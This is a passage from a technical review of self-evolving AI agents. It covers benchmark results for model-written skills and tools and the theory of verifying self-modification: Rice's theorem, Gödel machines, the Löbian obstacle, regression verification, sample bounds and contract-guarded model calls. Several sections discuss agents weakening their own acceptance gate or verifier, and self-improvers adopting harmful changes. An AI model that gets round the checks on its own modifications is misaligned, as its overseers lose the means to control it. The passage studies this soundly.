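| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| All tasks | 68.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% |

The generated skills made no measurable difference overall, although they made the prompts about four and a half times as long. The 95% interval for their effect is −3.8 to +2.0 points, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as that of the curated skills in SkillsBench. Shortened versions of the skills, without the examples or the reference notes, did no better.

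Many of the tasks could not have shown a benefit from a skill. Without one, the models already solved 28 of the 56 tasks more than 80% of the time, and they solved another 11 less than 30% of the time. A short guide to writing database queries, for example, adds little for a model that already writes them correctly 90% of the time.

The data-cleaning score fell, although it had room to improve. Huang attributes part of the fall to general advice that contradicted the task. One task asked for missing ages to be replaced with the median, but the reference notes recommended copying the previous value, and the output followed the notes. But the office-supply text lowered the score on the same tasks nearly as much, so any long preamble may have caused most of the fall. The generated skill and no skill also differ by only eight of 126 results.

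Huang's experiment is narrow. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, had to answer in a single reply and could not run code or revise the skill. The experiment also had no expert-written skill for comparison, so it is unknown how much good advice would help on these tasks.

### A passed task and a correct tool

A tool allows a stricter test than a skill, because anyone can run it on new inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, built their experiment around this possibility. An agent works through a session of eleven tasks, many of them involving invented file formats that it cannot know from training. It starts with a small library of tools and may add to it. Each session contains:

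- three seed tasks, which the supplied tools can handle
- two gap tasks, which need a capability that the library lacks, such as decoding a new format
- two variant tasks, which give the agent a chance to reuse a tool it made for a gap task
- one composition task, which needs several tools together
- one regression task, which tests whether an earlier capability still works now that the library has grown
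- two adversarial tasks, which use awkward or malformed inputs

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared five protocols. No-Evolution uses only the supplied tools. One-Shot writes a new tool and keeps it without testing it. EvoSkill-style writes strategies in plain language instead of code. ToolMaker-style runs each tool, diagnoses its faults and rewrites it. CREATOR-style first decides whether a tool is needed and then creates it. The last three are imperfect imitations of published systems. For example, the original ToolMaker checks its tools against supplied tests, but there were none in these sessions.

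The protocols barely differed in how many tasks they completed. All ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with three repetitions of eight sessions. On the 51 tasks per repetition that a program could grade, completion ranged from 29% to 36%, a difference of about eleven tasks out of 153 across the three repetitions. An earlier version of the paper reported 63% to 68% over all 99 benchmark tasks. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy now warn that counting ungraded tasks as complete when their answers look plausible can inflate such figures, which may explain part of the drop.

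The researchers then reran the sessions and saved the code of all 222 tools the agents made. They tested each tool on 10 to 22 hidden inputs for the capability it was meant to provide. They had written these conformance tests together with the gap tasks, before any tool existed.

Of the 222 tools, 215 failed on every hidden input, including all 119 from One-Shot, all 19 from ToolMaker-style and 77 of the 84 from CREATOR-style. Human-written reference tools passed every test. On average, the self-made tools ran without crashing on about half of the adversarial inputs but returned wrong answers.

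A separate trial with Claude Sonnet, a larger model, shows how a passed task can hide this. The session reached 95% completion, even though the decoder the agent wrote for one of the invented formats scored zero on all twelve hidden inputs. Checking a task's answer tests a tool on only one or two calls, or on none if the agent solves the task another way. In the main experiment, agents that made no tools did about as well as the others, so the new tools may have had little effect on success or failure.

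### Why the replay may have undercounted working tools

The 215 figure depends on how the hidden tests called the tools. Each agent chose its own function names, arguments and output formats, so one correct decoder might return a plain list of records while another returns the same list inside a larger structure. A test written for the first form will fail the second on every input. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy do not explain how their replay adapted the inputs and expected outputs to these differences, so a mismatch could account for some of the zeros.

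One published tool from the Sonnet trial looks suspicious in this respect. It computes a standard checksum from raw bytes and returns −1 for any other type of input. It scored zero for correctness but full marks for handling awkward inputs, as one would expect if the tests had passed it text instead of bytes. Alternatively, the tests may have covered more than the tool was meant to do. The benchmark assigns hidden tests according to the task for which an agent made a tool, so a helper that correctly performs one step may have been tested on the whole task.

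On one capability, checking records against a set of rules, CREATOR-style produced a tool with a perfect score in all three repetitions, so the replay could call at least some self-made tools correctly. This is better evidence that the replay worked than the full marks of the hand-written tools, which could have been written to fit the tests. Invented binary formats are hard enough that many of the other self-made tools were probably wrong. But the true share of faulty tools may be lower than 97%, and that estimate rests on one small model and eight sessions.

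A language model can read an unfamiliar function and adjust its call, so an unexpected output format may cause little trouble. Adjusting the call does not help if a decoder returns the wrong numbers.

### From a matching interface to correct behaviour

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores the interfaces of model-written tools separately from their behaviour. It collects 86 working tool servers, which are programs that each offer an agent a set of related tools, with 508 tools in total. A model receives only a description of what is needed and has to decide which tools to provide, define their inputs and write the code.

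Scoring starts by checking whether the server publishes a valid list of its tools and whether it starts. The next step measures how closely the tools' interfaces match those of the originals. Unit tests, most of them recorded calls to the original tools, then check the outputs, and a stricter set covers boundary cases and invalid inputs. Finally, a fixed agent tries to solve tasks with the generated tools, and a language model judges the results.

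Each model worked under two conditions, once writing everything in one pass and once with up to ten steps to run and repair its code. The table gives two models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage | GPT-5.1, one pass | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one pass | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid list of tools | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Server runs | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
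| Interfaces match | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Unit tests | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Strict unit tests | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Task success | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

With repair, nearly all the servers ran and most interfaces matched, but fewer than half of the tools passed the ordinary tests and only about a quarter passed the strict ones. The largest drop was therefore between matching the interface and behaving correctly.

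Repair helped mainly with faults that running the code exposes. Gemini 3 Flash rarely produced a working server in one pass but almost always did when it could run its code, and its later scores rose too. With repair, both models' unit-test scores were about half their interface scores. In one pass, this ratio was somewhat lower for GPT-5.1 and higher for Gemini, so the results for these two models don't consistently show that repair made a running tool more likely to be correct. A model can detect a fault when its code crashes, but it can't detect a plausible wrong answer unless it has the right one to compare.

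Task success was higher than the unit-test score in all four columns. A typical task uses only three tools, mostly on ordinary inputs, and an agent can work around a faulty one. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Xia and colleagues measure task success relative to the same agent's success with the original tools. Even so, the pattern matches EvolveTool-Bench's finding that a library can be good enough for current tasks while many of its tools would fail on other inputs.

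Some results for self-made tools are more favourable. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a method that writes, checks and revises tools while solving scientific problems. On a benchmark of 1,590 such problems, the paper reports better accuracy than earlier methods and more efficient use of tools. Because the method includes checks, the result applies to the whole cycle of writing, checking and revising tools, not to writing them alone.

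### Skills that later tasks put to the test

Agents can also draw skills from their past work, and this gives better results. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. An executor attempts tasks with the most relevant skills from a shared collection in its prompt. After each task, a curator reads the record of the attempt and adds, updates or deletes skills in the collection.

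In training, the curator starts with an empty skill collection and a group of related tasks. Its reward depends mainly on how many of the later tasks in the group the executor solves, with smaller rewards for valid edits, concise skills and a quality score from another model. A skill that reads well but doesn't help with later tasks earns little. Training changes the curator's weights but not the executor.

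Ouyang and colleagues tested the system on 140 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with the small model Qwen3-8B as executor.

| Who maintains the skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no skills) | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for the job | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the job | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as above | 61.2% |

The trained curator added 13.3 points over no skills, and 8.1 over the same model without the training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, added only 2.8 points, so feedback from later tasks apparently mattered more than general ability. The trained curator's result has a reported spread of 4.6 points, which makes its exact lead uncertain, but the effect is in the opposite direction from the one in SkillsBench. This is probably because the curator is given what happened in a real attempt, whereas the writing session in SkillsBench was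 given a task that it was not allowed to solve.

All three curators could add, revise and delete skills. The comparison shows that training improved their choices, but it does not show how much of the gain came from revising old skills and how much from writing better new ones.

### Rewriting skills that someone else made

Starting from an existing skill does not guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues gathered about 34,000 public skills and ran 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4% of the tasks without skills and 51.2% with curated skills. When it had to search the public collection, from which the researchers had removed the curated skills, it solved 38.4%. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none.

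Liu and colleagues then let the agent adapt the skills it had retrieved. It attempted the task, judged its own performance, and rewrote the skills into a set suited to the task, without access to the real test. Rewriting raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but when it did not, the score went from 38.4% to 37.9%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for which the public skills were more relevant, rewriting raised the score from 61.4% to 65.5%, compared with 57.7% without any skills.

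When the collection did not include the curated skills, rewriting skills raised the share of Claude's runs that opened at least one from 16% to 61%, but the success rate did not change. Getting an agent to read its skills is therefore not enough when they lack the information the task requires. When the curated skills were available, rewriting lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%, although the agent then opened skills in 95% of its runs.

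A method that needed fewer resources revised each skill without information about the task. The model wrote test questions, ran an agent on them with and without the skill, judged which answers were better and revised the skill. This resembles an acceptance gate, except that the model both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Claude's score rose by 1.9 points in two of the three settings and fell by 1.0 in the third. Such a check can detect an unclear skill more easily than a false one, because a model that gets a fact wrong when writing the skill will make the same error when judging the answers.

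### Information, feedback and the missing comparison

The self-made parts that helped usually contained information the model lacked at the start of the task, such as a lesson from an earlier attempt or a correction from running the code. Most of those that failed restated the model's general knowledge, which was either already available to the agent, as in the database queries, or wrong for the specific case. Saving this knowledge as a skill did not make it more accurate, but it gave the next session a reason to trust it.

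Checking new skills also matters, but the studies check them in ways too different to measure the effect across studies. In SkillsBench and Huang's experiment, the agent received its new skill without any test of whether the skill helped. In SkillOS, the curator learned from success on later tasks during training, but no step compares the old and new skill collections before an edit takes effect.

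None of these studies compares building new tools or skills with editing existing ones under equal checks. SkillsBench compares self-written skills with curated ones whose authors knew more, and it doesn't test whether agents can edit a working skill. Tool-Genesis compares writing a tool in one pass with repairing it, but only the agent that repairs can run its code. Liu and colleagues' rewriting starts from human work and adds a practice attempt, and SkillOS mixes additions with revisions throughout.

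A fair comparison of editing a tool with replacing it would give the same model a working but imperfect tool in two arms. In one arm, the model would edit the tool. In the other, it would write a replacement with the same interface without seeing the old code. Both arms would have the same budget, feedback and hidden tests, including tests of everything the old tool did correctly. The poor record of self-written parts is evidence against installing them unchecked, but until someone runs such an experiment, it does not show that a new part is less likely to be correct than an edited one.

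## Why greater freedom to change makes checking harder

Logic and learning theory partly answer whether a new part is harder to check than an edited one. They separate difficulties caused by a part being new from those caused by the size of a change or the number of candidates an agent tries. They also help explain why self-evolving agents almost never prove that their changes help.

### No checker works for every program

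In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on all automatic checkers. Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it returns the correct total for every invoice, but not to properties of its text, such as whether it contains a loop. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

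The proof rests on the fact that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a company had a perfect checker for invoice tools and one tool that reads every invoice correctly. For any program P and input x, the company could add a first step to the tool that runs P on x and ignores the result. The altered tool would still read every invoice correctly if P stops, but would never return anything if P runs forever. Checking the altered tool would therefore show whether P stops on x. This would solve the halting problem, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

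The altered tool in this argument is an edit of a correct program, so Rice's theorem applies to adapted programs too. Even when the original program is correct, no checker can decide for every possible edit whether the result is still correct. Similarly, in the worst case, repairing a plan has no general advantage over making a new one. Any advantage of editing must come from needing less work in practice.

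Much can still be checked in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and compilers do something similar when they reject some harmless programs to exclude a whole class of errors. Engineers can also restrict the language, for example by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions, or require each program to come with a proof, which is usually far easier to check than to find. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, adds that the theorem depends on infinite ranges of inputs, which matter little for a machine that will meet a limited number of events in its lifetime. But a finite range can still be far too large to test. A field of 100 letters, for example, has more than $10^{141}$ possible contents.

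Building an electronic circuit can be harder in practice than checking one. A program checks whether two simple circuits agree by searching for an input on which their outputs differ. To build a circuit from a set of components, it has to search among circuits for one that is right on all inputs, so the search includes a checking problem. Seshia (2012) notes in *Sciduction* that industry routinely checks whether circuits agree, while building them this way was practical only in very limited settings. The extra work lies in finding a correct circuit, since checking a finished circuit takes the same work however it was made.

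### What a Gödel machine must prove

The Gödel machine requires a proof of every change instead of relying on tests. It starts with two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and collects rewards, and the other searches for proofs. Rewrites can replace either program. The proof searcher begins with axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the ways the environment might behave, the rewards, and the rules of arithmetic and probability.

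When the searcher has written a program that would rewrite the machine, it needs to prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

$$u[s(t) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=1),\, Env(t)] \;>\; u[s(t) \oplus (\text{switchbit}=0),\, Env(t)].$$

Here $s(t)$ is the complete state of the machine at time $t$, $Env(t)$ is the state of its environment, and the switchbit is a single bit that starts the rewrite. $\oplus$ means "with that bit set as shown". The function $u$ is the expected sum of all rewards from then until the end of the machine's life. The formula means that switching now has higher expected utility than not switching.

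The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of carrying on without the rewrite, which includes the chance of finding a better one later, since the machine keeps searching. A rewrite that improves on the current program is therefore still rejected if waiting for a better one is worth more. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, which says that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative. The left-hand side includes the effects of every change the rewritten machine later makes to itself, so a single proof covers the rewrite's consequences for all later rewrites.

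This requirement would be very hard to meet for the invoice tool, because the agent would have to prove that installing an edit today is worth more, over all the company's future invoices, than looking for a better one. It would need axioms about which invoices will arrive, what each kind of error costs, and how the language model will respond to each document.

Some target theorems are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program first spends a long set-up phase earning nothing. A short proof shows that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. The machine may also be able to prove easily that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief installation time, without calculating either utility exactly.

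No one has found such a proof for a substantial change to a complex learning system, such as an agent built on a language model. The main obstacle is that nobody has axioms describing the tasks users will bring. Without them, the same edit may help under some assumptions about those tasks and do harm under others. The model's output also depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to derive from them how one new sentence in a prompt will change the success rate. The machine can use facts it has observed as premises in a proof, but a hundred successful runs do not logically imply anything about the next one.

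The search for proofs is also very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries every program that might output a proof and gives each one a share of the time that halves with each additional bit of length. He proves that this method is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is one divided by the program's share. For a 100-bit program, it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would take about 40,000 years to reach the first step of such a program. A prover that guesses well could avoid most of this work, but it could not supply the missing premises.

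A machine that adopts only changes it can prove are improvements would miss some good changes even with unlimited computing power. This is because, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems can adopt improvements without proof because they rely on a benchmark score instead, but they can also adopt harmful changes.

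### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has a further problem when an agent tries to replace the part of itself that reasons about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this problem in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, and *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explained it later that year.

Let $S$ be the formal system in which the agent reasons. Suppose that $S$ is consistent, that it includes ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list its axioms. The system is sound if everything it proves is true, which means that for every statement $A$,

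$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } A, \text{ then } A.$$

Löb's theorem shows that $S$ can prove the sentence above for a particular $A$ only if $S$ can also prove $A$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where $A$ is "0 = 1". The sentence then means that $S$ never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that $S$ is consistent, and a consistent $S$ cannot prove that.

The obstacle for a self-changing agent then follows in steps:

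1. The agent takes an action only after proving in $S$ that the action is safe.
2. It considers handing over to a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in $S$.
3. The agent can prove that, for every action the successor takes, $S$ proves that the action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude that all those actions are in fact safe.
5. For this it needs the sentence "if $S$ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action the successor might take.
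6. By Löb's theorem, $S$ can prove that sentence only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The agent would therefore have to show that each of the successor's actions is safe, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that is better at finding proofs. It cannot give blanket approval even to an exact copy of itself. A Gödel machine seems to face the same difficulty when a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in control of later changes, because the value of the rewrite depends on which changes the searcher approves.

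An agent that reasons in a system $S$ can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if $S$ can prove the weaker system sound. But that successor can then approve only a still weaker one, so strength falls with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever, but says they have a "nonstandard flavor" that is probably unavoidable.

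Weaver's own approach adds a symbol, □, which means "is assertible", or has a perfect rational justification. The agent may always infer □$A$ from $A$, but it has no general rule for inferring $A$ from □$A$, and this avoids the contradiction. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that it proves no false statement of arithmetic if the original system is sound. He then changes the rule for acting so that whenever $A$ permits an action, □$A$ permits it too. An agent can then act once it learns that a trusted assistant has proved $A$, without checking the proof.

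A successor that takes actions of its own is harder to approve. In Weaver's solution, the first agent has to prove that its action will make success assertible $\kappa_1$ times over (□□□…), the second $\kappa_2$ times, and so on, with each number one less than the number before it. If $\kappa_1$ were 1,000, the numbers would reach zero after a thousand successors. Weaver avoids this by giving them no definite values, which is mathematically consistent but hard to interpret. The proofs are also weaker than one might want, since the system has no general way to infer success from "success is assertible many times over". The designer has to make up for this by writing a rule that lets agents act on the weaker proof.

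*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revives the idea that an agent could prove that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. They sketch proofs that certain such agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, an assumption they concede is "bold and unjustifiable". Their results are also about stability, giving conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, but they do not help it decide whether a particular change is an improvement.

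The obstacle is less serious for an agent that needs approval for one change at a time. If each candidate comes with its own proof, a fixed checker can check it line by line without relying on a successor's reasoning in general. The obstacle returns when the agent may replace the checker. Weaver suggests limiting the successor to proving theorems, which for a self-modifying machine could mean barring it from rewriting certain parts of its code. Preventing an agent from changing its verifier is the same kind of restriction.

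### An old version in place of a specification

Proof is much more practical when it only has to show that a change left existing behaviour intact. A proof of correctness normally needs a specification. Seshia observes that even experts struggle to write complete specifications, and that doing so can take more effort than creating the design by hand. An old version that works can serve as much of the specification.

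*Regression verification* (Godlin and Strichman) studies how to prove that two successive, closely related versions of a program are equivalent. No method can do this for all programs, but the paper gives three reasons why it should often be easier than proving one version correct. First, nobody has to specify what the program should do. Second, the problem divides naturally into smaller ones. Third, proofs about loops and functions that call themselves can usually start from an obvious hypothesis, that the two versions match at each iteration or call. *Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014) also covers versions that should agree only on some inputs, or that should differ in a precisely stated way.

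Suppose the agent edits the invoice tool by adding a test at the top. Invoices that carry the new supplier's tax number go to new code, and all others go to the existing code. With $N(x)$ for "invoice $x$ carries the new supplier's number", the claim to prove is

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if not } N(x), \text{ then } \text{new}(x) = \text{old}(x).$$

The test sends any invoice $x$ without that number to the existing code, which is the same in both versions. The prover can therefore replace that code with a placeholder $f$, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Both versions of the tool then return $f(x)$, so they agree for these invoices. *Regression Verification*, an early outline of the method by Strichman and Godlin, uses such placeholders for unchanged functions and treats any shared data that a function reads as part of its input.

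The prover never had to examine the code that reads invoices, however long it is. Yet the proof covers every possible invoice from every other supplier, while the archive covers only 1,000. The proof works equally well if the agent puts the new code in a separate tool and adds a rule that routes invoices to it. So some of the apparent advantage of editing comes from leaving the old code in place, which an agent can also do when it builds something new. Either way, the proof doesn't cover the new supplier's invoices, for which there are still only five samples.

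A change inside a calculation takes more work, because the prover has to find a relation between the two versions that holds at every step. Felsing and colleagues give an example with a function that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$. The old version returns 0 if $n$ is 0 or less, and otherwise computes $g(n) = g(n-1) + n$. The new version carries a running total $s$. It returns $s$ if $n$ is 0 or less, and otherwise computes $h(n,s) = h(n-1,\,s+n)$. The claim is that $g(n) = h(n,0)$, and a solver took about three seconds to find the relation that proves it:

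$$g(n) + s = h(n,s).$$

When $n$ is 0, both sides equal $s$. If the relation holds for $n-1$, then $g(n)+s = g(n-1)+n+s = h(n-1,\,s+n) = h(n,s)$, so it also holds for $n$. Setting $s$ to 0 gives the claim. Neither the solver nor its user needed the formula for the sum, $n(n+1)/2$. According to Felsing and colleagues, the effort depends mainly on how much the versions differ, and much less on how long or complicated they are.

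This is also why the method works badly for large rewrites. If the agent writes a new tool to replace the old one for all invoices, the two programs may share no functions, and their loops may not match up. The prover then has to work out what each program computes, which is about as hard as verifying them separately. Even a small change can affect how other functions are checked, because the prover can't substitute a placeholder for the changed function, or for any function that calls it, unless it first shows that the change doesn't affect the result.

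Changes to an interface also make checking harder. The method in *Regression Verification for unbalanced recursive functions* (Strichman and Veitsman, 2016) compares functions that take and return the same types of data. In the example above, the new function has an extra input, and someone had to specify that it starts at 0. If a new invoice tool returns its entries in a different structure, someone has to define which new entry corresponds to which old one. A mistake in that definition could make the proof worthless.

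An old version can also be wrong. The invoice tool misread 100 of the 1,000 archived invoices, and a proof of full equivalence would guarantee that its replacement misreads them in the same way. An edit that repairs these errors must behave differently, so the proof must allow the repairs without allowing new mistakes. Strichman and Godlin ask the user to judge whether a difference is a bug or a legitimate change. They warn that a single change can produce an exponential number of examples to review.

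Strichman and Veitsman use partial equivalence, which requires two versions to give equal outputs only when both finish. A new version that hangs on every invoice would meet this definition, so the agent also needs a proof that the new version finishes.

Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because their output can vary from run to run. Under the standard definition, a program with varying output is not equivalent to itself (Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman, 2012). If an edit leaves the model and its prompt alone, a prover might represent the model with the same placeholder in both versions, assuming that the same prompt always gets the same reply. This no longer works once the agent edits the prompt. Regression verification therefore suits the ordinary code in a harness far better than prompts, written skills or weights.

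### Learning from examples while the learner changes

When proof isn't feasible, an agent has to rely on examples, and learning theory gives estimates of how many it needs. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine whether the usual guarantees still hold when an agent can change the kind of predictor it learns. A predictor is anything that takes an input and returns an answer, such as the invoice tool.

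The guarantee they consider is called "distribution-free PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability". A family of predictors has this property if, for any tolerance $\epsilon$ and risk $\delta$, some number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a predictor whose error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the family. The same number must be enough for every distribution of inputs and their correct answers.

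Whether such a number exists depends on the family's capacity. For yes-or-no answers, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family contains a predictor to match every possible combination of answers.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sorts the numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Polynomials of degree $d$ have a VC dimension of $d+1$, so those of degree 9 can match any labels on ten points, even random ones. A perfect score on those ten points would not show that the agent had learned anything. If the agent raises the degree whenever doing so improves its score, every step will look like progress, but the agent's capacity can grow without limit.

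Their main theorem states that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the set of all predictors the agent can reach has bounded capacity:

$$\text{VC}(\text{all reachable predictors}) \le K < \infty.$$

When the bound exists, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to $(K + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon^2$. When it does not, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately is not enough, because an agent that is one fixed program at any given moment has zero capacity at that moment, but a series of rewrites might turn it into any program.

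To keep capacity bounded, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance gate with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers chose before looking at the validation examples. It must also reduce the error rate on those examples by at least $2\epsilon + \tau$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest likely gap between measured and true error rates for any predictor in the family, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth having. With $R$ for the true error rate and $\hat{R}$ for the measured one,

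$$R(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}(\text{new}) + \epsilon \le \hat{R}(\text{old}) - \epsilon - \tau \le R(\text{old}) - \tau.$$

With high probability, every accepted change is therefore a real improvement of at least $\tau$, and the agent can reuse the same validation examples for any number of candidates. The rule also limits how many changes can pass. If the error rate starts at 20%, the best predictor in the family has an error rate of 5%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 15 changes.

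This protection requires large gains. With $\epsilon$ at five points, a candidate needs a measured gain of more than ten points, while the best searches that Darzi and colleagues ran gained only 4 to 8 points in total on held-out tasks. The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to a regress, because whatever protects the gate must itself be protected, and they do not claim to solve it.

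The theorem gives the condition for a worst-case guarantee but does not predict how well a given agent will do. Its authors note that large neural networks often perform far better than such bounds suggest. The theorem also assumes that examples come independently from a fixed distribution, whereas a new supplier's invoices change the distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that some agents would destroy their own ability to learn, but those agents value extra capacity for its own sake. A real agent's capacity is always finite because computers have finite memory, so the practical question is how large that capacity is compared with the available data.

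### Counting candidates in bits

A simpler calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose someone fixes a program before collecting $n$ independent test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. There are $2^b$ possible programs of $b$ bits, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most $2^b e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

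$$n = \frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With that many examples, an agent can search the whole set of programs in any way and pick any one of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate of the chosen program will be at most $\epsilon$ above the measured rate. The table uses 0.05 for both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

| What the agent can choose from | Bits | Examples |
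|---|---|---|
| One program, fixed in advance | 0 | about 600 |
| A list of 1,024 programs, fixed in advance | 10 | about 2,000 |
| Every program of 100 bits | 100 | about 14,500 |
| Every program of 10,000 bits | 10,000 | about 1.4 million |

At eight bits per character, 100 bits is about twelve characters of code, and 10,000 bits is a short program of 1,250 characters. The sample sizes in the table are sufficient for a guarantee, though an agent may be lucky with far fewer. Even if the 1,000 archived invoices were a random sample of future ones, they would support a free choice among only seven candidates at this level of certainty. Reducing $\epsilon$ from five points to half a point multiplies every sample size in the table by 100.

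A small edit has an advantage here because it limits the number of possible programs. If the incumbent is fixed, edits that take 100 bits to describe can produce at most $2^{100}$ different programs, even if each program is 10,000 bits long, while writing a program of that length from scratch allows $2^{10{,}000}$. The advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. Ten successive 100-bit edits, all guided by the same examples, can lead to as many programs as a single 1,000-bit edit, for which the bound is about 139,000 examples.

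Designers can restrict new parts in the same way. An agent that builds a tool by choosing one of 1,024 ready-made designs has only ten bits of freedom, even though the tool is new to it. Seshia recommends such restrictions for automatic program construction in general, because they shrink the search and a learner with no restrictions can't generalise beyond its examples. A language model also narrows the choice, because it gives most strings of characters a very low probability. If the model and its instructions were fixed before anyone collected the test data, a candidate with probability $p$ under them counts as $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For ordinary-looking code, that can be far less than the code's length in bits.

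Reusing the same examples throughout a search probably explains much of why the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain shrank on the full Polyglot benchmark. An agent can avoid most of this problem by separating the search from the final check. It can search as widely as needed with one set of examples, choose a single candidate, and then test it on examples that played no part in the search. About 600 of these are enough, whether the candidate is a one-line edit or an entirely new program. If the candidate fails and the agent uses the results to revise it, those examples are no longer fresh. Testing a hundred successive candidates on separate fresh sets, with a total risk of 5%, would take about 1,500 examples per candidate, or 150,000 in all, though sequential acceptance tests can reduce the number.

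## Proving that a generated agent program obeys its rules

A contract can make up for some of the evidence that a newly built component lacks. If an agent writes a tool with a precondition and a postcondition, and a verifier proves that the tool meets this contract, the proof covers every input the precondition permits, including invoices from suppliers the company has never dealt with.

### Candidates that a verifier accepts or rejects

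In deductive program synthesis, a user states what a program must do, and the system searches for a program that provably does it. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. A rejection often comes with a counterexample, an input on which the candidate breaks the specification, and the search uses it to avoid repeating the mistake. Since no verifier can settle every case, such systems also reject any candidate they cannot prove correct within a time limit.

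Component-based synthesis assembles candidate programs from a library of existing parts, each with a contract stating what it requires and what it guarantees. The verifier relies on these contracts and does not examine the code inside the parts. For example, if one part guarantees a sorted list and the next requires one, the first part's output is valid input for the second.

A language model does not fit into such a library, because it can return any text at all and so no useful contract is true of it. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, get around this by wrapping each model call in ordinary code that enforces a contract. Their system, whose name stands for Self-Evolving Verified Agents, looks for the agent program $f$ that solves

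$$\max_f \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} R(x, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)) \;\text{ for every input } x.$$

$D$ is a set of training examples, and the reward $R$ scores each output between 0 and 1. $\Phi$ is the precondition and $\Psi$ is the postcondition. The reward is averaged over the examples and guarantees nothing about new inputs, whereas the postcondition must hold on every valid input, even when violating it would earn a higher reward.

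### A guarded call on the invoice tool

Suppose the company requires every reading of an invoice to be either the word "unreadable" or a ledger entry whose line items sum to its total. A guarded model call enforces this rule as follows:

1. A prompting program puts the invoice and some instructions into a prompt.
2. The model replies, and a short program extracts the ledger entry from the reply.
3. A checker adds up the line items. If they match the total, the call returns the entry.
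4. If they do not match, the call adds the error to the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed limit (five attempts in the experiments).
5. If every attempt fails, a fallback program that uses no model returns "unreadable".

For example, an invoice might list items of $120.00, $80.00 and $45.50 and a total of $245.50. If the model reads the second item as $30.00, the checker computes a sum of $195.50 and rejects the entry. The next prompt includes both the sum and the stated total, which gives the model a chance to find its mistake.

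The call can return only an entry that the checker has just accepted or the output of the fallback, and the verifier has already proved that the fallback obeys the rule. With $G_\theta$ for the guarded call when the model has weights $\theta$, it follows that

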